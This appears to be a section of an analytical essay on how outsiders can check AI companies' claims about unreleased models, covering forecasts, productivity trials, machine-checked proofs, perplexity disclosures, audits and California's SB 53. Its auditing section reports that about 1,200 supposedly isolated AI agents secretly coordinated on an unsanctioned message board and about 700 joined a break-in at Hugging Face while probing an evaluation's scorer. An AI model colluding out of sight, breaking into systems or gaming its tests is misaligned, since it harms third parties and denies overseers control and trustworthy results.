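Redwood Research tried to quantify the error in Amodei's forecast. It read the forecast as giving about a 65 percent chance that AI would reach 90 percent within six months, and guessed that its own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning that what happened was a little more than twice as likely under Redwood's forecast. That should move an outsider slightly towards Redwood's view. However, Redwood had not published a full forecast beforehand either, and its new estimate, that AI would take 9 to 15 months to reach 90 percent, may also have been slightly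 early.

Amodei's later statements about the present are a better reason for doubt than his prediction, because a chief executive can find out what share of his company's code its AI writes. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He then told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported the first answer.

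Redwood Research concluded that outsiders should not put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks but should still believe precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the documents a developer publishes about its tests of a new model, because it thought more people check those before publication. Redwood had learned some of what it knew from private conversations with Anthropic employees, so in this case some insiders helped to correct another.

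Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", although he might not have predicted the specific direction of coding. That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast but too wide to test a forecast for the next six months.

Outsiders also disagree about what the code figures mean. Redwood Research guessed that engineers who had AI write 90 percent of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output if the code was as good as before, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

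### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company would not release it to the public. Sceptics could easily take this for advertising, because buyers could not try the model and Anthropic kept most of the weaknesses secret until someone could fix them.

But Anthropic did let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test the model. One of the institute's tests is a simulated computer network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in a row. The model completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, and a newer version later did so in six of ten.

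These results, from a tester with nothing to sell, support Anthropic's central claim that the model could carry out long attacks by itself. They do not show how the model would do against a company whose security staff were trying to stop it. They also do not clearly show that the newer version was better. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still have got six or more of the nine successes in twenty attempts about 18 percent of the time.

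### How experience can mislead

Insiders often rely on first-hand experience as well as tests. They use unreleased models every day, and many say the models make them much faster. A 2025 METR trial gives reason to be careful with such reports, even when the speaker is honest and has no secrets to keep.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do on those projects, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Becker and colleagues then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models of early 2025. METR paid the programmers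 $150 an hour, and they usually recorded their screens.

The trial measured the percentage change in the time a task took:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative number means that AI saved time.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
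| Measured result | +19% |

After many hours of being slowed down by AI, the programmers still thought it had saved them time. The machine learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier developers, were even further off.

Programmers were much better at other judgements. Their forecasts of how long a task would take correlated fairly well with the actual time, at about 0.6. They could also tell which tasks suited AI, since it did not slow them down on those where they expected it to help most. They misjudged how long tasks would have taken without AI. If a task took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it, a programmer who believes that AI cut the time by 20 percent must think the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. The programmer never does the same task without AI, so has no actual time to check that belief against.

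An insider can accurately report what a model did and still misjudge how much difference it made. An employee at an AI company who says "the model fixed this bug in an hour" is reporting something she saw. If she says that it has made her team five times faster, she is relying on an estimate of how fast the team would have worked without it, which she could not observe.

Becker and colleagues warned against reading too much into the slowdown itself. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects were large and had high standards. The 95 percent confidence interval was also wide, from 2 to 39 percent slower.

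The models have since improved. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Those ten now took an estimated 18 percent less time when AI was allowed, and the newcomers took 4 percent less, although both results were consistent with no change. METR considered both figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

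By November 2026, METR was comparing AI models with each other instead. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot did not test whether participants could tell how much faster they were, but it suggests that the early 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers today.

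People may still overestimate their gains from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. They typically estimated that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The seven highest estimates were of tenfold gains or more. METR could examine the public work of two of these seven people, and was confident that both had overstated the value of what they produced. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

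The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's strongest internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR's review of the company put the acceleration of its models at only about 1.9 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered them with little thought. The two numbers also measure different things. Employees who write code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish, so the company as a whole speeds up much less.

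Anthropic's formal estimate was much better than the polls. In the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times, slightly below METR's figure, which also took account of newer unreleased models. This fits Redwood Research's advice to trust system cards over conversation. But surveys in official documents can still be unreliable. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February, it found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

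Outsiders, by contrast, had expected too little acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speedup, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. This surprised Zvi, since people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. The uncertainty range of METR's estimate includes 1.3, so Greenblatt may not have been far off. Still, the insiders were right that progress was speeding up, although their figures were much too high to use.

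### Which kinds of claim have done best

The claims fall into four types: demonstrated results, present capabilities, forecasts with dates, and judgements of danger. A demonstrated result is something a particular model did on a particular occasion. A present capability is something a model or a company can do in general.

| Type | Claim | What emerged | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated result | o3 scored over 25% on FrontierMath | Probably true of the version tested, but the released model scored about 10% | 4 months |
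| Demonstrated result | Gold-medal score at the olympiad | Sound proofs, unconfirmed working conditions | Proofs published at once |
| Demonstrated result | GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | False | Days |
| Present capability | Q* was an important advance | True | 10 months |
| Present capability | Mythos Preview could carry out advanced cyberattacks | Supported by a government tester | Weeks |
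| Present capability | AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code | False by the usual measure | Weeks |
| Dated forecast | AI will write 90% of code in 3 to 6 months | Late, probably by at least 8 months | 6 months |
| Judgement of danger | Q* could threaten humanity | Undecided | Still open |

Two of the three claims about demonstrated results held up, as did two of the three about present capabilities. Claims about demonstrated results still have the better record, because the two that held up came with a score on a defined test, and outsiders could correct the false one without OpenAI's help. To check the claim about Q*, outsiders had to wait ten months for the company to release a product.

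Insiders were most reliable when they reported test results, whichever type of claim they made. They went wrong when they added something they had not measured. OpenAI's staff had not checked whether mathematicians already knew the answers to the Erdős problems, and Amodei seems to have had only a rough idea of Anthropic's share of AI-written code. With o3, it was listeners who made the untested assumption that the product would match the score.

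One failed forecast is weak evidence about forecasts in general. On the same evening in March 2025, Amodei also said that Anthropic's models might reach ASL-3 that year, the level in its safety policy at which a model could help an unskilled person make weapons of mass destruction. In May, Anthropic applied the protections for that level to its new model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. Amodei was nearly right, though he was forecasting a decision that his own company would make. He was also 70 or 80 percent confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years, a forecast that nobody can judge before March 2027.

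Insiders' judgements of danger have almost no track record. The publicly known version of the Q* letter gave no date and described no particular harm, so nothing that has happened since could clearly count for or against it. For outsiders to be able to judge such warnings later, insiders would have to say what they expect to see if the danger is real, and by when.

### How much six cases can tell us

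People remember these cases because something about them was surprising. An unsurprising claim that proves accurate rarely gets further news coverage, and a false claim about a model the company never released may never be exposed. The first gap makes insiders look less reliable than they are, the second makes them look more reliable, and it is impossible to say which matters more.

Six claims are too few for a precise estimate of how reliable insiders' claims are, even if the six were a random sample. If we count Q*, o3, the olympiad and Mythos Preview as successes and the other two as failures, and start with no idea how reliable such claims are, we could be 95 percent confident only that between about 29 and 90 percent of insiders' claims are true. A strict judge might count o3 as a failure, which would leave three successes out of six.

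Hindsight also affects how we divide up the claims. Readers in 2023 met the invention of Q*, the danger and the boardroom quarrel in a single story, but it is easy now to treat them as separate claims. An evaluator could make insiders look good by scoring only the claim about the invention, or bad by scoring only the one about the quarrel.

Nearly all of these claims were about how powerful AI is. None was an assurance that a model was safe, which is the claim a company has most reason to make and outsiders have most reason to check. The cases also provide little evidence about the false-report rate, because the failures here came from misreading evidence or speaking loosely, and a company that invented results would try to make sure nobody could check them.

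Nobody seems to have systematically scored insiders' claims based on private evidence. Redwood Research scored one forecast by one person. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel records dated forecasts from many people, but these are about public events rather than what the forecasters have seen inside a company. A proper study would record every insider claim based on private evidence when it is made, including the boring ones, along with what would count as true. People with no stake in the answer would then score the whole list, say, two years later. Anyone could start such a study with the claims in the Axios article, although the sources would need to be more specific about what they saw.

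## How private evidence can be checked

Most claims about unreleased models are harder to check than OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems, but a company can show part of its evidence without publishing all of it. It can release something a model produced, publish a measurement, open its files to a third-party assessor, or report confidentially to a government. Outsiders learn something different from each method, but they still have to trust someone about the evidence they can't see.

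### Proofs found by unreleased models

A proof is unusually easy to check because its correctness does not depend on who found it or how. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem that asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they can break down when a smooth flow develops a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving finite answers. OpenAI published a written proof and a second version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof.

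Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, found that the Lean code does not match what the paper says. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The computer check therefore supports the claim that OpenAI's system solved the problem, but it does not verify the written argument that mathematicians had been studying for a month.

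In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the same model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In late November Engadget wrote, in *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, that confirming them could still take some time. An outsider estimating how much the model has proved should count only the results that have passed a check.

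Mathematicians have gone much further in checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. Mathlib is a large public library of mathematics written in Lean, and its contributors checked four things:

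1. **The statement.** The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording.
2. **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported file.
3. **The match.** Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. **The logic.** Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

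Each check rules out a particular way of being misled. Without the third, for example, the code might have proved an easier theorem under the same name. The contributors also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a public log kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. The log records that an independent rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check. These repeated checks are stronger evidence than several employees describing one test, because the checkers fail for different reasons. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check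 new results* points out that a bug in one version of Lean's checker is unlikely to be present in another.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, still lists the problem as unsolved. The listing is little evidence of whether the proof is correct, because the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the Associated Press that truly understanding the proof would be difficult and take a long time (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026).

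On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, posted a Navier–Stokes proof of their own. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. At that point, outsiders could fully check only one of the two claims Alpöge had made that day.

### What a correct proof leaves open

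The Lean check confirms that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it doesn't confirm anything about Claude's role in the proof. Mills described the model as an unreleased version, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement did not say which version he had used. Alpöge says that he chose the approach and that Claude supplied decisive steps. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), he also published a timeline of the work from 6 October to 16 November, which he says Claude compiled. An outsider would need the records of their sessions to check any of these claims about Claude.

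These details matter to anyone using the proof as evidence about AI. Finding the central idea unaided is more impressive than filling in the steps of an expert's plan, but the finished code would look the same in both cases.

Outsiders also need to know about failures. When OpenAI published ten proofs in August, it said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) remarked that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If OpenAI spent $2,000 on each of 500 problems and solved only ten, the real cost was $100,000 per proof. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* raises a related objection to an OpenAI announcement about an Erdős problem. To show that a new model is more capable, a company has to show that its earlier models could not have found the same proof, because otherwise the new result might only reflect a longer search.

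A proof checker also cannot show where an idea came from. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by the route he and Alpöge had been following with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Some people accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI strongly denies wrongdoing. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the proof's origins were circulating before the company announced it. OpenAI's logs could probably settle the dispute, but outsiders cannot read them.

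A company can also ask experts to vouch for a result before it releases everything. In October OpenAI said that an unreleased model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It gave the proof to five outside physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the 1,147-page written proof remained secret and that the physicists did not claim to fully understand it. OpenAI convened the committee, which would be a serious weakness if outsiders had only the committee's word, but publishing the code let other people repeat the most important part of its work.

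### A number the company measures itself

A company that wants to show outsiders some of its private evidence about AI risk may have to publish measurements, because most of that evidence is not a proof. Jakub Pachocki published such measurements on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's internal scores for how well its models predict text after pretraining.

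A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity measures how low a probability the model gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens to which the model gave the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

If a model gives the two tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, its log-perplexity on that text is about 1.15. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, so lower is better. The table converts OpenAI's scores into the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

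| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI says it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully in steps |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solve open mathematical problems |

OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Outsiders can therefore predict little about what the next model will do, even from an accurate score.

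Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but says that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. The disadvantage to OpenAI is a reason to admire the disclosure if the figures are accurate. It is only a weak reason to believe that they are, because false figures would not have given competitors any true information.

Outsiders have to trust OpenAI about the test itself. Hindustan Times reports that the company measured its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. If copies of that code had got into the training data of later models, those models' scores would have improved even if they were no better at predicting unfamiliar text.

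One other company, Microsoft, has used the test. It got OpenAI's permission to run its own MAI-2 base model on it and published a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*, a Chinese news report. This shows that other companies can run the test, but it does not check the scores of OpenAI's own models. Someone outside OpenAI would have to run those models to do that. Microsoft also has a financial interest in OpenAI, since it owns a stake that could be worth more than $100 billion, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*.

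Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki admitting four limits of perplexity as a measure. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, small drops in the score may mean large gains in ability.

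The shape of OpenAI's curve is also in doubt. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts the possibility because OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data.

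Mowshowitz mentions another possible distortion. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published scores may not correct for this. Suppose a model scores 0.91 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens. If a new method divides the same text into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well will score 1.01. An uncorrected change could hide real progress after GPT-4 and make the later improvement look more sudden than it was. OpenAI could resolve the doubt by publishing scores per character, which do not depend on how a model divides the text.

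Other researchers mostly welcomed the disclosure but doubted that perplexity could do everything Pachocki wants. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until they can monitor their models better. Ajeya Cotra, of METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove accuracy, and that Pachocki set no first limit or date. The curve also measures only capability, so even outsiders who trust it cannot tell from it whether OpenAI can control the models, which is what worried the employees who spoke to Axios.

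### Assessors who see the files

Questions about control usually require someone to look inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The public would read a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes its regulators would get the full version. Financial auditors already work roughly this way.

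Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much an audit can prove. At the first, which is the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, a good audit can catch a company's mistakes and make lying harder, but outsiders still have to trust the company not to hide things from the auditor.

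METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, shows what an assessor can add. METR reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

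Outsiders have better grounds for believing that the attack happened than for believing METR's account of the motive. Hugging Face had its own evidence of a break-in and disclosed it before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR's account of the motive is an interpretation of what the agents wrote, which may not fully explain why they acted. The account is still useful to people who disagree about the danger, because an agent that breaks into another company out of something like curiosity about its test raises different problems from one that is simply cheating.

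In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed in September that developers embed third-party evaluators inside their companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit may become misleading within days or weeks because models and safeguards change so quickly. Embedding could solve this problem, since an evaluator who is always present could see a new model before the company decides how to use it.

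Since the pledges, METR has completed its review of the pace of Anthropic's research. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspects that the unredacted version of the report contains perplexity scores like OpenAI's, though he says he has no inside information. Embedding implies a continuous presence, which a single review does not provide. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September also provides for external auditors, but the Associated Press described it as self-policing, and no court can enforce it.

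The pledges' value depends on terms the public may never see. Brundage and colleagues say that developers usually grant access through private contracts and can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. If an embedded evaluator needs the company's permission to publish bad news, outsiders learn little more than they would from the company's own statements. Outsiders should therefore ask who chooses the evaluators, what the evaluators can refuse to sign, and whether they can tell the public if the company denies them access.

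### Who judges the assessor

An outsider who relies on an assessor still has to decide whether to trust it, because the assessor, like the company's insiders, knows things that the outsider does not.

Money is the most obvious threat to independence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. Such moves are common in a small field. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, for example. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

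Shopping around for auditors can be harmful even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company's safeguards are inadequate, and that an auditor approves adequate safeguards 90 percent of the time and inadequate ones 10 percent of the time. If the company hires one auditor and the auditor approves the safeguards, the outsider's estimate should fall to about 5 percent. But if the company quietly hires three auditors, who make their mistakes independently, and publishes only a favourable verdict, inadequate safeguards would get at least one approval 27 percent of the time. The outsider should then put the chance that they are inadequate at about 10 percent. A rule that companies must announce each audit before it starts would prevent this.

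Brundage and colleagues also suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees financial auditors, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Outsiders would have to trust another institution, but its work would be easier to check. It would find out whether auditors saw what they said they saw, declared who paid them and followed their own methods, without having to decide whether a model is dangerous. A competent person with no knowledge of AI can judge much of this conduct.

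Brundage and colleagues also have interests at stake, since some of them work at METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models and could get more work if audits became normal. This is a reason to examine closely how much auditing they recommend, but it hardly weakens their point that companies should not assess their own work.

Outsiders can also judge assessors by their track record, which builds up faster than a record of AI catastrophes would. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was well below the staff's guesses but above what METR's team had expected. An assessor that wanted to please the company or confirm its own views would probably have reported something else. Giving a second assessor the same access would be a better test, because outsiders could see whether the two independently reached similar conclusions.

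### Confidential reports to government

Governments can also require companies to share evidence. The main American example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in September 2025. Its main requirements apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the act, different audiences receive different information.

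| Information | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Everyone | The documents, without what the company may redact |
| Summary of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing directly |
| Report of a critical safety incident | The same office, usually within 15 days | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
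| An employee's warning | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act on it | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |

The second row is the most relevant to unreleased models, because a company has to report, every three months by default, on the risks of models that it uses but does not sell. The officials receive a summary that the company wrote, but the act does not give them the test results or the model. Whether they can spot a misleading summary depends on how much expertise they have.

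The duty to report incidents is also limited. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Mills's sources said their companies had struggled to control the models in internal tests. If those tests were meant to provoke deception, California may never have received an incident report about them.

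SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The largest developers face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a finding that it had lied about a dangerous model would hurt it much more than the fine.

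The act protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers and give the employee monthly updates on their response.

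An engineer outside the safety teams who sees an alarming result may not have this protection. The act also does not protect anyone for talking to a journalist, so the employees who spoke to Axios could not rely on it. An employee who uses the official route may do more good, because the attorney general can investigate, but the public may not learn about the warning for a year or more.

Anthropic's employees gained another protected way to report concerns when its shares began trading in November 2026. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who tell a regulator, a member of Congress or a supervisor about suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee who believed that Anthropic's prospectus had misdescribed its safety tests could use this protection, but one who thought the models were dangerous and the prospectus accurate could not.

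Confidential reporting lets officials act on evidence the public cannot see, which is its main advantage. But it also puts them partly in the insiders' position. If an official says she has read the reports and that there is or is not cause for alarm, the public has to weigh another claim it cannot check. She probably has less money at stake than the company, though she may want to defend her past decisions.

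### Whether checking ends the dispute

Checking can end a dispute about a particular fact. Nobody who accepts the Lean checks can reasonably believe that the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved. But people who accept the proof still disagree about what it shows about AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, comparing the announcement to a private company saying it had produced a huge quantity of enriched uranium. The article adds, however, that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

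In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The 26 percent estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an assessor would need to check a sample of those ratings before outsiders could rely on the exact figure.

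Suppose an assessor confirmed both findings. Someone worried about AI that rapidly improves itself would point to the rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and a sceptic would point to the pace. The two findings are compatible, as a simple calculation shows. If AI did a share *s* of the work in no time at all, and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of:

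1 / (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 0.26, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. A share of 50 percent would double the pace, and a share of 90 percent would make research ten times as fast. The formula is crude, because AI also helps with work it does not lead and may do extra work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. This may partly explain why METR's estimate of the acceleration, about 1.9 times, is higher. But the calculation shows why people who accept that AI leads a quarter of the research can still expect either a modest speedup or a dramatic one, depending on whether they think the rest will be much harder to automate.

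The technology writer Ramez Naam leans towards the modest answer. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That is a fair challenge to the claim that an explosion has already begun, but it is weaker evidence about the next two years, because most of the speedup in the formula above comes late. Flat results on one company's tasks could be followed by a rapid rise or continue indefinitely.

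The two sides could make further checking more useful by saying in advance which results would change their minds. A sceptic might agree to become more worried if Claude's share of the work passed 50 percent and an assessor found that the pace had more than doubled. Someone who expects an explosion might agree to become less worried if the share passed 50 percent but the pace barely changed. An assessor could then report which of these had happened without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.
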